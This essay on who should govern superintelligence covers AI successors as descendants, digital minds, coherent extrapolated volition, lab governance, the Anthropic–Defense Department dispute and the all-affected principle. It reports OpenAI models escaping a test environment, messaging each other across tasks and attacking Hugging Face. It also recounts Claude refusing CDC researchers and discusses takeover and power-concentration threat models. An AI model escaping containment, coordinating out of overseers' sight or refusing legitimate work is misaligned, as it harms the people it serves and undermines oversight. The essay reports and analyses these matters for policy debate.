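Bostrom's 2003 definition of existential risk concerns "Earth-originating intelligent life", not just humans. An asteroid could wipe out all such life, but a superintelligence that killed every human might not, because it would itself be intelligent life that originated on Earth.

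The economist Robin Hanson thinks that people should see future human-level AIs as family. In a 2023 Quillette article, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, he calls them "literally our descendants". He uses "genes" to mean whatever shapes the behaviour of a creature and its descendants, and argues that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. He says people are now giving AIs tendencies towards laughter, friendship, law and democracy, which those AIs will tend to pass on to the AIs they build. He also argues that natural selection does not favour a generation that fights its own descendants for being strange.

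He compares people who fear AI to someone who would forbid anyone to leave Earth, in case the settlers' descendants one day outnumbered and killed those who stayed. He argues that before any settlers exist, both groups are equally our descendants, and there is no reason to favor the one on Earth.

Hanson's argument may weaken the instinct to treat AI as an alien invader, but natural selection is a poor guide to ethics, since it has also favoured infanticide in some species. The claim that AIs will inherit human values is a prediction, and people worry most about the cases in which it is wrong. Even if it is right, people could be proud of AIs as their descendants and still object to being killed by them.

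The question is harder for strict utilitarians, because species makes no difference to them. If AIs replaced humanity and lived equally good lives, the deaths of eight billion people would still be a disaster, but the value of the long future would not be lost. A utilitarian who wants to delay AI for the sake of that future must therefore explain why AI successors would have less valuable lives than human descendants.

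In the ten-year example, suppose AI successors would achieve nine tenths of the value that human descendants would have. A takeover would then destroy only a tenth of the future's value, and it would take 23 billion future people, ten times as many as before, to justify the wait. If the successors would achieve just as much value, no number of future people would justify it. The choice would then depend only on the people now alive, and for them launching at once had the better total.

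One possible explanation is that AIs might not be conscious. A universe of machines that felt nothing would contain no happiness, however much they built. Another is that AIs might pursue goals that allow little well-being for anyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, gave the example of an AI that is trained to make people smile and ends up filling the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

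Neither possibility is certain. Developers train AI systems on human writing, so the systems might inherit more of what people value than the smiley-face example suggests. But if the future is as large as Bostrom thinks, even a small expected shortfall would justify a long delay. Humans are known to care about their own happiness, while an unknown AI may care about nobody's, so ignorance about AI minds does not make the two futures equally good on average. Utilitarians who think satisfying preferences is good in itself, even for beings that aren't conscious, will find this argument less persuasive.

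Many people would prefer human descendants even if AIs were just as happy. This preference is coherent, much like wanting one's own language or family to survive. But it is partial towards humanity, so someone who holds it cannot present the case for delay as an impartial calculation.

### Minds that could outnumber us

AIs might also have interests while humans are still in charge. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that some AIs could have far stronger claims to resources than any human. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets superhuman amounts of well-being from a given quantity of resources. Robert Nozick had earlier imagined such a being, the utility monster, as an objection to utilitarianism, which seemed to require sacrificing everyone to it.

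Digital minds could reach this status in several ways. Someone with enough hardware could copy one exactly, so a digital population could grow as much in months as a human one does in centuries. Each mind might need little energy. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. A mind on fast hardware might experience thousands of years in one calendar year, and its designers could free it from the boredom and pain that evolution gave humans.

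Rejecting utilitarianism would not be enough either. Most governments give aid to those who need it most or would benefit most, and digital minds might qualify ahead of humans on either ground. If owners routinely deleted old minds to make room for newer ones, huge numbers of mature beings could face very early deaths and have a strong claim to help. Restricting concern to beings that already exist would not avoid the problem, since an existing digital mind could still benefit from running faster.

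Shulman and Bostrom warn that ignoring the interests of digital minds could be a moral catastrophe and that respecting them naively could be a disaster for humanity. They recommend deciding in advance which kinds of minds to create. This is sensible because the choice gets harder afterwards. On most views, a company owes nothing to a billion needy minds it hasn't built, but once they exist, switching them off may be killing them.

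Counting the interests of digital minds would not by itself give them a say. If each copy had a vote, whoever owned the most hardware could create a majority by running more copies. A law against cruelty to them could protect them without that danger, much as laws protect animals that cannot vote.

### Whose wishes would guide a superintelligence?

A developer who had to give a superintelligence a goal could not wait for philosophers to settle these questions. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would want if "we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where people's improved wishes agreed.

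His simplest illustration involves two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would grant his request without helping him. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) tries to give people what they would ask for if they knew more facts, had considered more moral arguments, and understood themselves better.

Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. The AI would also need much broader agreement to push humanity towards a particular future than to prevent one. Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting procedure that could replace itself if people's improved wishes favoured something else. He first expected his essay on CEV to stay current for several weeks, but two days later he wrote that it was already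 obsolete. The idea remained in use, and *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on the explanatory website Arbital, calls it far too difficult a goal for anyone's first advanced AI.

CEV would count people's wishes without letting them vote, because the AI would act on its prediction of what they would want. Power would stay with the people who designed the procedure, as Yudkowsky recognised when he wrote that the "decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision".

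Those designers must first choose whose wishes to include. Yudkowsky chose all living humans, with no extra weight for the programmers. He included infants, although he worried about extrapolating each infant separately. A six-month-old has no wish to become an adult, so an AI that served only the infant's own wishes might turn the infant into something strange. Under CEV, everyone else's wishes would help determine how children grow up.

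Arbital gives three reasons for leaving out other mammals. First, humans might be wrong to think that animals matter, and if they are right, their own extrapolated wishes will protect animals anyway. Second, animals' extrapolated wishes might be bizarre or cruel. Third, some people do not care about animals, so those who do should have to use some of their own influence to protect animals.

The Arbital page concedes that the first two reasons would equally justify leaving out everyone except the developers. The argument therefore depends mostly on the last reason, and on the related point that animals cannot support the project or get angry about being excluded. Arbital applies the same reasoning to the dead. "Everyone alive" is a simple line that people could agree on without bargaining, and the dead cannot object to being left out.

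But newborns and uncontacted tribes cannot complain either. Arbital includes them partly because ignoring powerless living people seems especially unfair, and partly because they will be present in the future the AI shapes. Both reasons apply to a living chimpanzee. The other reasons, that relatives might take offence and that the rule for whom to include should stay simple, are practical. They may be enough for a political settlement, but they do not show that a chimpanzee's interests matter less than a baby's.

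Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (2023), proposes including all sentient beings, among them animals and any future digital minds, since a superintelligence could help or harm them too. One objection is that ants or dust mites would outnumber everyone else, so their wishes would determine the outcome. Moret replies that the AI would act on what ants would want after reflection, which might be very different from what they want now, and would look for the outcome that best reconciled everyone's wishes. This makes it less certain that ants would dominate but doesn't rule it out. It is also unclear how much of the original ant would remain once it had been improved enough to have views on the future of the world.

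Arbital suggests that even with a narrow base, a small minority with strong feelings could prevent cruelty to animals, since most people would gain little from it. This protection fails if the majority does gain from cruelty. Arbital considers a case in which 90 per cent of people, even after reflection, would want the right to create artificial people and hurt them. As a safeguard, it suggests letting the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors approve or reject the result. If they rejected it, the AI would try again without the parts of people's wishes that would disregard everyone else. This might prevent the cruelty, but it gives the contributors a veto that the rest of humanity lacks.

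The rule for combining people's wishes matters as well as who is included, because a rule that gives everyone equal weight can still lead to a terrible outcome. In a 2023 addition to the Arbital page, Yudkowsky accepted Thomas Cederborg's criticism of a bargaining scheme in which everyone starts with an equal chance of becoming dictator. Under that scheme, if 1 per cent of people truly wanted to create a hell for others, and hell were a hundred times as bad as heaven is good, they could demand control of the whole future in return for not creating it.

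A critic commenting on the same page doubts that "everyone alive" is an obvious cutoff. Others could ask for equal weight for every human who has ever lived, extra weight for people who are already powerful, or a share for future generations. Equal weight for the living would also sharply reduce the influence of almost every AI researcher, investor and regulator, so it might not prevent conflict among the people most able to start it.

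CEV cannot settle this dispute by itself, because the AI has to start with somebody's wishes. Yudkowsky preferred to start with living humans and let them decide later whether to include chimpanzees. If the designers started with every sentient being and that proved a mistake, the nonhuman beings might outvote any attempt to correct it. Starting with only humans avoids that danger, but it lets humans, who already keep chimpanzees in cages, decide whether chimpanzees' wishes count.

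## Should developers decide, or elected governments?

Whoever builds the first superintelligence will have to choose whose wishes it starts from. At present, that choice would fall to the staff of a private company. Many people think elected governments should make such choices instead. The companies' defenders reply that governments aren't ready to make them.

### The case for the developers

Developers know their systems better than outsiders do, because they see unpublished test failures and work with new models months before anyone else. In September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios observed that such insiders have the clearest view of AI's progress but also the strongest incentives to keep racing.

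AI developments can also come faster than a legislature can schedule committee meetings to discuss them. That month OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", and two days later it announced that an unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

Speed isn't always a reason to let the companies decide, though. In July a group of OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They took more than 17,000 actions over one weekend, much too fast for any regulator to keep up. But OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring. The attack is a good reason to have someone on site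 with the authority to stop a system at once, but that person need not work for the company that profits from it.

Another argument starts from the failure of governments. Its supporters would prefer a competent worldwide body to manage the arrival of superintelligence, but none exists, and they expect little from committees. They argue that if someone is about to build a system that could kill everyone, the few people able to prevent it may have to act without asking the rest of the world. Alignment researchers call such an action a "pivotal act". A common example is using one safe AI to stop anybody from building an unsafe one.

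Some researchers who accept this also think that those few people have no right to decide what happens afterwards. They argue that if the Romans had been able to fix their morals permanently, slavery would still be legal, and that people two thousand years from now may think as badly of our morals as we do of Roman ones. So the group should remove the immediate danger, then hand the larger questions to some process in which people can keep arguing and changing their minds. If the group did this properly, it would hardly matter who was in it, because any conscientious group would leave the future equally open.

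This position gives developers little say over the outcome, but it relies heavily on their character. Its supporters expect that anyone competent enough to align a superintelligence would also be sane enough to give up control of it. They also say that serious researchers mostly reject nationalism and want to keep their own opinions out of the result. But engineering skill is weak evidence that someone is willing to give up power, and people may feel differently once they have power. Handing over control neutrally is also hard because somebody has to choose the process, as Yudkowsky admitted about his own proposal. And an entirely open future could include torture, so anyone who wanted to rule that out permanently would have to fix part of the outcome.

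A company could even acquire this kind of power without seizing it. *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how. The builders of a superintelligence must decide whose instructions it follows when its written rules are unclear, and who may change those rules. The obvious choice for both is the project's governing board. If superintelligent labour then grows to more than 99 per cent of the economy, the board may become something like a world government, and it would decide whether to give power back.

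### Companies as trustees

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to make their boards act like trustees, who must put other people's interests ahead of their own. Such a board has to consider humanity's interests, but it doesn't give humanity a say in its decisions.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In October 2025 it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

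In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI accepted conditions on its restructuring, and the attorney general, who supervises charities in the state, agreed not to object to it. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its public purpose, sell itself, or create new shares that carry votes on directors (with an exception for some acquisitions). On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not what stockholders stand to gain or lose. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee effectively has the right to approve the company's actions in this area, and it can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.

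California's elected attorney general gets 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change in the company's mission or control. Senior people from the company must also be available to meet with his office every quarter. But the memorandum doesn't give him or anyone else outside the foundation a vote on who sits on its board.

Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust with five trustees. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that they hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of the company's directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a plan for the trustees to elect one member of a five-member board at first, rising in stages to three. By the time Anthropic sold shares to the public, the trust elected most of the board. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation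 with the company, and Anthropic says none of them has a financial stake in it. The trust works through the directors it picks and the advice it gives, whereas OpenAI's committee can stop a particular model.

The trustees' lack of a financial stake is an advantage over OpenAI's arrangement. The OpenAI Foundation owns shares in the company worth close to $200 billion, so holding back a profitable model could shrink the foundation's charitable budget. Investors also have more to gain since the restructuring, which removed a cap that would have sent any profit above 100 times the value of an investor's original holding to the nonprofit, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

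OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* claims that the company has the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. There is some evidence that its safety committee does its job. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had formally requested delays to two models, that its questions had delayed others, and that nobody at the company had resisted. In the testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes, he didn't say which models were delayed or why, so outsiders cannot judge whether the delays were serious.

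The Hugging Face attack was a harder test. A team at OpenAI had noticed in May that agents working on separate tasks were sending each other messages. On 27 June the company's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. It has not said publicly whether the safety committee knew about any of this before the attack. The committee's members serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff.

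OpenAI's written rules have also lagged behind its models. In its Preparedness Framework, the policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, OpenAI promised an update before any model reached the "critical" level of capability. It then classified GPT-6 Astra as critical in cyber operations while the April 2025 version was still in force. The company did pause some of its work, add safeguards and promise to revise the policy. Rules that OpenAI writes after the fact may still be good, but the public has to trust the company to write them well.

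In September, every member of the foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the board of the company it supervises. Two recent appointees to both boards run businesses that are prominent OpenAI customers. The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, who has worked at the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to its board and safety committee. At the company he is only a non-voting observer. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a requirement that, within a year, the foundation have a second director who is not on the company's board, and Christiano's appointment appears to meet it. These two directors can question the board's decisions, but the other members can outvote them.

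Anthropic's trust has been tested less publicly. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post written before the trust gained its majority, complained that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish it, and that the company had not published the details. This matters more because the founders hold 50.1 per cent of general shareholder votes, and the trust can restrain them only if they cannot easily rewrite its terms.

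Some critics would abandon trusteeship altogether. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises policymakers who believe in the danger to give the heads of AI companies no influence. It argues that a plan that fails if Altman refuses isn't workable. It also argues that Altman couldn't save the world by agreeing, because OpenAI's backers might replace him if he tried to close the company, and some other company or country would carry on if he succeeded.

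The case against a veto is strong because people who stand to earn fortunes from a system are poor judges of whether to forbid it. That argument holds even without the website's low opinion of the executives' honesty, which rests partly on private dealings that readers can't check. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has accused technology companies of a long habit of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states.

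Giving developers "no sway" goes further than giving them "no veto", though, and is harder to defend. The website recommends consulting independent researchers and specialists in chips, data centres and monitoring. They would be useful, but OpenAI has admitted that one of its main monitoring tools did not run during the July tests, and an inspector would have to ask the company why.

### The case for elected governments

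A law can bind every developer in a country, including those that would rather not stop. Companies lack this power, which is one reason their leaders keep asking for outside restraint. The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in the autumn show that executives can slow their own companies for a while, but they cannot slow Google or Meta. A chief executive who fears falling behind also has less reason to race if a law holds back rivals too.

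Elected governments also have authority from citizens, who choose their leaders under laws that define their powers. Nobody elected Amodei, as he admits, and knowing more than voters about a model doesn't give him the authority to impose its risks on them. Similarly, a town decides whether to build a bridge, even though a structural engineer may know better than anyone how likely it is to fall.

Elected governments are also accountable for their decisions. Voters can remove them, legislators can call officials to testify, and judges can strike down their orders. Someone who dislikes a company's decisions can stop buying its products, but that won't protect them if the company's next model gets out of control.

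In practice this accountability is patchy. Voters choose a president for many reasons, and his AI policy may be a small one. Control of advanced AI could also make a government harder to remove. Forethought warns that a leader could have AI systems made loyal to him personally, or that a small group could keep the systems best at strategy, cyberwarfare or weapons design for itself. It recommends that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers and that more than one branch of government supervise its use. People who want elected governments to decide therefore have reason to support limits on what any one official can do with AI.

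### The dispute over military use

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, went to court after failing to agree on who should set limits on the department's use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The department's terms allowed it to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could neither see how the department used Claude nor shut the model down.

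In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet be trusted with autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also said that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law did not address.

These are different kinds of reason. A developer who has tested a model is well placed to say that it will make mistakes on a battlefield. But whether surveillance law protects citizens well enough is a political question, and in answering it Anthropic was in effect standing in for Congress. The department argued that Congress had already drawn the line by making some uses lawful and others not. That position respects the legislature, but it also means that any gap in an old law counts as permission until Congress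 closes it.

On 24 February Amodei and colleagues met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said his other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to protect sensitive systems from sabotage. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits, which would treat the company as essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

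Amodei replied publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations, and wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". He told every military contractor to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence.

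Hegseth is unelected too, though an elected president chose him and the Senate confirmed him. His complaint would be serious if a company could decide, case by case, what an army may do. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Such a call during an operation would give an executive a say in a military decision. But the California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

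A supplier's refusal also amounts to a veto only if the buyer has no other supplier. Hegseth himself said the department had many other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to one. The charge would be more convincing if every leading developer insisted on the same terms, because a few companies would then be setting rules for the armed forces.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. The judge found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them, and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. The law in that case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.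 The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei to say that they were "very close" to an agreement, which is hard to reconcile with treating Anthropic as a saboteur. The judge accepted, however, that the department could buy its AI from another company.

The government won the other case. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed one company's financial losses against the prospect of judges managing military technology during a war. On 25 September it upheld Hegseth's decision, two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this second law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system, a broader phrase than "adversary".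 The majority did not require malice. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, because it had already refused to answer researchers at one agency.

That agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem, so the example is weak evidence of how the military version would behave. The broader worry is harder to dismiss. At the May hearing, one judge called Claude "a fundamental black box", while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's action "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Henderson later dissented, arguing that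 this law also requires malicious intent.

The courts also disagreed about why Hegseth had acted. The California judge concluded that he was retaliating against public criticism, while the appeals court attributed his decision to the failed contract talks. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that the appeals ruling could reach far beyond AI. A haulage company that refuses to send its drivers into a war zone without protection might also count as a supply chain risk.

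The California injunction still blocks the wider measures, but the Washington ruling lets the department exclude Anthropic from its own contracts. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that American companies otherwise risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

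The judges are deciding whether officials obeyed the law, so a win for either side would not settle who should set limits on military AI. Congress could settle that by passing a statute. So far, the main negotiators have been one chief executive and one under secretary, who exchanged drafts by email. Congressional committees learned of the designation from a letter Hegseth sent when he made it.

The case does support one claim made for governments, that they can be forced to explain their decisions. A private company sued the defence secretary and made him produce his reasons, which filled four pages. Nobody could have made Anthropic explain why it agreed to drop most of its restrictions.

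### Who was in the room

Despite the dispute, companies and government still cooperated elsewhere. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July employees' letter on slowing development, involved many more people than usually decide such things. Their views matter because they know the technology and because a slowdown could cost their employers dearly. But the people outside AI who would live with the results had no part in the letter.

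Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed in September, calling for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could tell the public some of what only developers now know, provided they are free to report what they find. Still, chief executives led this effort, and no legislature was involved in either promise.

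On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Four days earlier, his administration had beaten Anthropic in the appeals court. The voluntary accord calls for internal controls and an outside auditor at each company. Trump said the firms would "self-police", the Associated Press reported.

His signature gives the accord some democratic authority, since voters chose him. But he did not use the power to compel, which is the main thing a government can add to promises companies could make by themselves. The accord sets no legal penalty for a company that breaks it, and Congress never voted on it. The six signatories were also the businesses the accord is supposed to restrain. If the advice to give lab heads no veto is right, this was a poor way to write the rules, because each of them could have refused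 to sign.

### People whom national elections leave out

If Congress passed a strict law on superintelligence, with inspectors and heavy fines, it would be accountable only to American voters, and Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population. Everyone else would share the risk of a catastrophe without a vote on how much risk to take. The military dispute also gave less weight to people outside the United States. Anthropic refused to support surveillance of Americans, but its terms allowed the department to analyse foreign intelligence.

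Some foreign governments have influence because their countries host essential parts of the supply chain for advanced chips. Forethought expects this to give Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan bargaining power in the early stages of very rapid AI progress, because new factories are slow to build. People in Nigeria or Bangladesh don't have this source of influence. Forethought also warns that a democracy could become autocratic once its leaders no longer need citizens to work or fight for them, so even American voters might lose their influence.

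People who are not yet born cannot vote. Thomas Jefferson worried about this, and told James Madison that the earth belongs to the living. He thought every law should expire after 19 years, because otherwise one generation would be ruling the next by force. Forethought applies the idea to AI and suggests that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless legislators renew them. It cites Intelsat, the project that built the first global communications satellite network. Intelsat's members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

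If Congress passed an AI law in 2027 with a 20-year limit, it would come up for renewal in 2047, when children born in 2028 would be old enough to vote. They could then change the rules their parents' generation had made, but they couldn't reverse an AI launch that had gone wrong in the meantime. There would be no renewal vote at all if that launch had killed everyone or left one government permanently in charge.

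## The case for giving everyone affected a say

An American AI law could affect people in Nigeria or Bangladesh, but they could not vote on it. The all-affected principle, that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it, would give them some influence. Many current defenders of the principle apply it to companies as well as governments.

*The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) illustrates the idea with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire builds a huge gun in Texas and fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. The weather improves in some countries and gets worse in others. Texas leaves him alone, and the federal government is too dysfunctional to notice. Better government in the United States would not solve the problem. If American voters supported the gun because they expected to benefit, people in the countries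 with worse weather would still have no say. In the novel, one country responds by sending soldiers. A company that launched a superintelligence would put the rest of the world in a similar position.

The principle goes back to Justinian's sixth-century code of Roman law, under which everyone had to approve what affected them all alike. The rule applied to guardians who shared responsibility for a child, and it didn't require the child's approval. In 1970 the American political scientist Robert Dahl restated it as a right to take part in any government whose decisions affect you. He thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he saw that it could lead to awkward results. The same person might deserve a vote on schools but not on zoning. People who paid more tax could demand more influence because they had more at stake. A Latin American friend had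 also told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections.

### A vote cannot decide who may vote

Suppose the town that may close its primary school holds a referendum, and people disagree about whether to include a neighbouring village that sends children there. The town has 1,000 voters, 600 of whom want to keep the villagers out. The village has 500, all of whom want to take part. If only the town votes on whether to include them, the villagers lose by 600 to 400. If both places vote, the villagers win by 900 to 600. Either way, the result confirms the electorate that somebody chose beforehand, and holding an earlier vote to choose that electorate would raise the same problem of who gets to vote.

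Democratic theorists call this the boundary problem. Frederick Whelan argued in a 1983 essay that democratic procedures cannot settle which group of people should use them. Most countries have never tried to solve it. They inherited their borders from wars and treaties and hold elections within those borders.

The all-affected principle offers a rule for choosing the voters before a vote, but it is hard to apply because who is affected depends on what the voters decide. Suppose a rich country votes on whether to give foreign hospitals free use of a powerful AI model. If the proposal passes, it changes the lives of patients abroad, but if it fails, their lives go on as before, so they arguably had no claim to vote. Nobody can tell whether they had a claim until after the count. Macdonald's *The All-Affected Principle and Global Political Legitimacy* argues that naming the likely outcomes in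 advance doesn't help either, because it prejudges what the vote was supposed to settle.

Robert Goodin proposed a solution in an influential 2007 article. He would include everyone a decision might possibly affect, so the foreign patients would get a vote whatever the result. Because the proposals on the ballot also depend on who drew them up, he treats any outcome as possible in any decision. A legislature could in theory do something that affects almost anyone, so he concludes that we should in principle give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything".

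Goodin himself calls this "wildly impractical". Macdonald adds that the idea of being affected now makes little difference to the proposal, because the conclusion is the same as giving every human being an equal vote. She would start with existing institutions, including companies, and study whom they affect. For AI, that would mean working on how outsiders can influence Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's safety committee before designing a world parliament. She acknowledges the objection that this could entrench the injustices of existing institutions. Her approach also works less well for a system that nobody has built, because its effects can't yet be studied.

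In *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024), Mark Warren narrows the all-affected principle to effects on people's essential interests, by which he means their ability to develop their capacities and govern their own lives. Losing food or shelter counts, but missing a film because the cinema is full doesn't. He also points out that voting is only one kind of influence. People can protest, sue, join an advocacy group or argue in public, and many of these methods work across borders. So being affected by another country's decisions need not entitle someone to vote there.

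This deals with most of Goodin's absurd cases, but it leaves out hardly anyone when the decision is whether to launch a superintelligence, because the launch could kill everyone and death ends every essential interest a person has. Although giving everyone on Earth a say over parking charges looks ridiculous, giving them a say over this decision looks quite natural.

### How much influence each person should have

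Giving everyone affected a say leaves open whether their votes should count equally. Warren thinks people have a stronger claim to inclusion the more a decision affects their essential interests. Fung and Gray note that many institutions already work roughly this way. For example, a school's parent–teacher association admits the parents at that school, not the whole town.

The choice between equal and proportional influence could reverse the decision about when to launch superintelligence. In the earlier example of a ten-year wait, waiting would win if everyone had one vote and cast it out of narrow self-interest. If each vote were instead weighted by how much waiting would change that person's own chance of reaching the new world, the old person's vote would count about eight times as much as the young person's. Adding up the weighted votes would then give the same result as counting expected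 survivors, and launching at once would win.

Proportional influence is hard to achieve because somebody has to estimate the stakes. It also runs against how power usually works. Fung and Gray describe the philosopher Thomas Christiano's argument that the person with more at stake in a bargain tends to have less power. Someone who needs a job to pay the rent cannot walk away as easily as the employer can. Similarly, the patients who would gain most from faster medical progress, and the poor countries least able to protect themselves if AI went wrong, have almost no way to pressure an AI company.

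### The rival rule: only those subject to a decision

Many theorists prefer the all-subjected principle, under which only people who must obey a decision are entitled to a say in it. They argue, in reasoning that goes back to Locke and Rousseau, that because a government can force its subjects to do things, it owes them a justification that it doesn't owe to people it merely affects. If a country raises its interest rates, foreign exporters may suffer, but nobody orders them to do anything. The principle also keeps electorates manageable and mostly matches existing citizenship.

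Warren objects that states no longer control much of what shapes their citizens' lives. However well a country governs itself, trade, migration and climate change still affect it from outside. Under the all-subjected principle, such effects fall outside the scope of democracy unless someone enforces them by law.

Applied to superintelligence, the rule has the strange result of giving more people a say over banning dangerous systems than over launching them. A company has authority over its employees but not over a farmer in Bangladesh. If it launched a system that later killed the farmer, he would have been affected by the decision but never subject to it, so he would have had no claim to a say. A treaty banning such systems would bind people in every country that signed it, so they would all have a claim.

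Defenders of the all-subjected principle could reply that exposing someone to lethal force is at least as serious as giving them orders. They could also point to Forethought's warning that the board in charge of a superintelligence might end up as something like a world government. Everyone alive would then be its subject, and giving people a say only after they have a ruler would be too late to be much use. On either reply, the all-subjected principle gives a say to nearly the same people as the all-affected principle.

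### Might it be enough to count people's interests?

Some critics accept that everyone's interests matter but deny that this gives everyone a claim to power. Laura Valentini, whose view Fung and Gray report, thinks decision-makers should take affected interests into account almost everywhere. She lived in Britain during the Brexit referendum but could not vote because she was not a citizen. She believes she was entitled to some influence because she helped sustain the country's shared institutions, not simply because the result affected her. In her view, people who contribute to an arrangement should have a say in changing it.

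Basing people's say over AI on how much they contributed to it would give many people a weaker claim. An engineer or a prolific online writer has contributed more to today's models than a farmer who has never used the internet, but all three could die in the same catastrophe. Contribution seems a better reason to give someone a share of the profits than a say over that risk.

Anna Stilz has a different worry, that a vote may do little to protect people. The Navajo can vote in American elections, for example, but are too few to defend their interests that way. In a vote across a continent or the whole world, many people would also lack the information to know which choice served them. These problems are reasons to protect basic rights however a vote turns out. Stilz adds that outsiders' votes can undermine a group's ability to govern itself by its own values. This objection has less force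 for transformative AI, since a nation's right to govern itself hardly includes a right to endanger everyone else.

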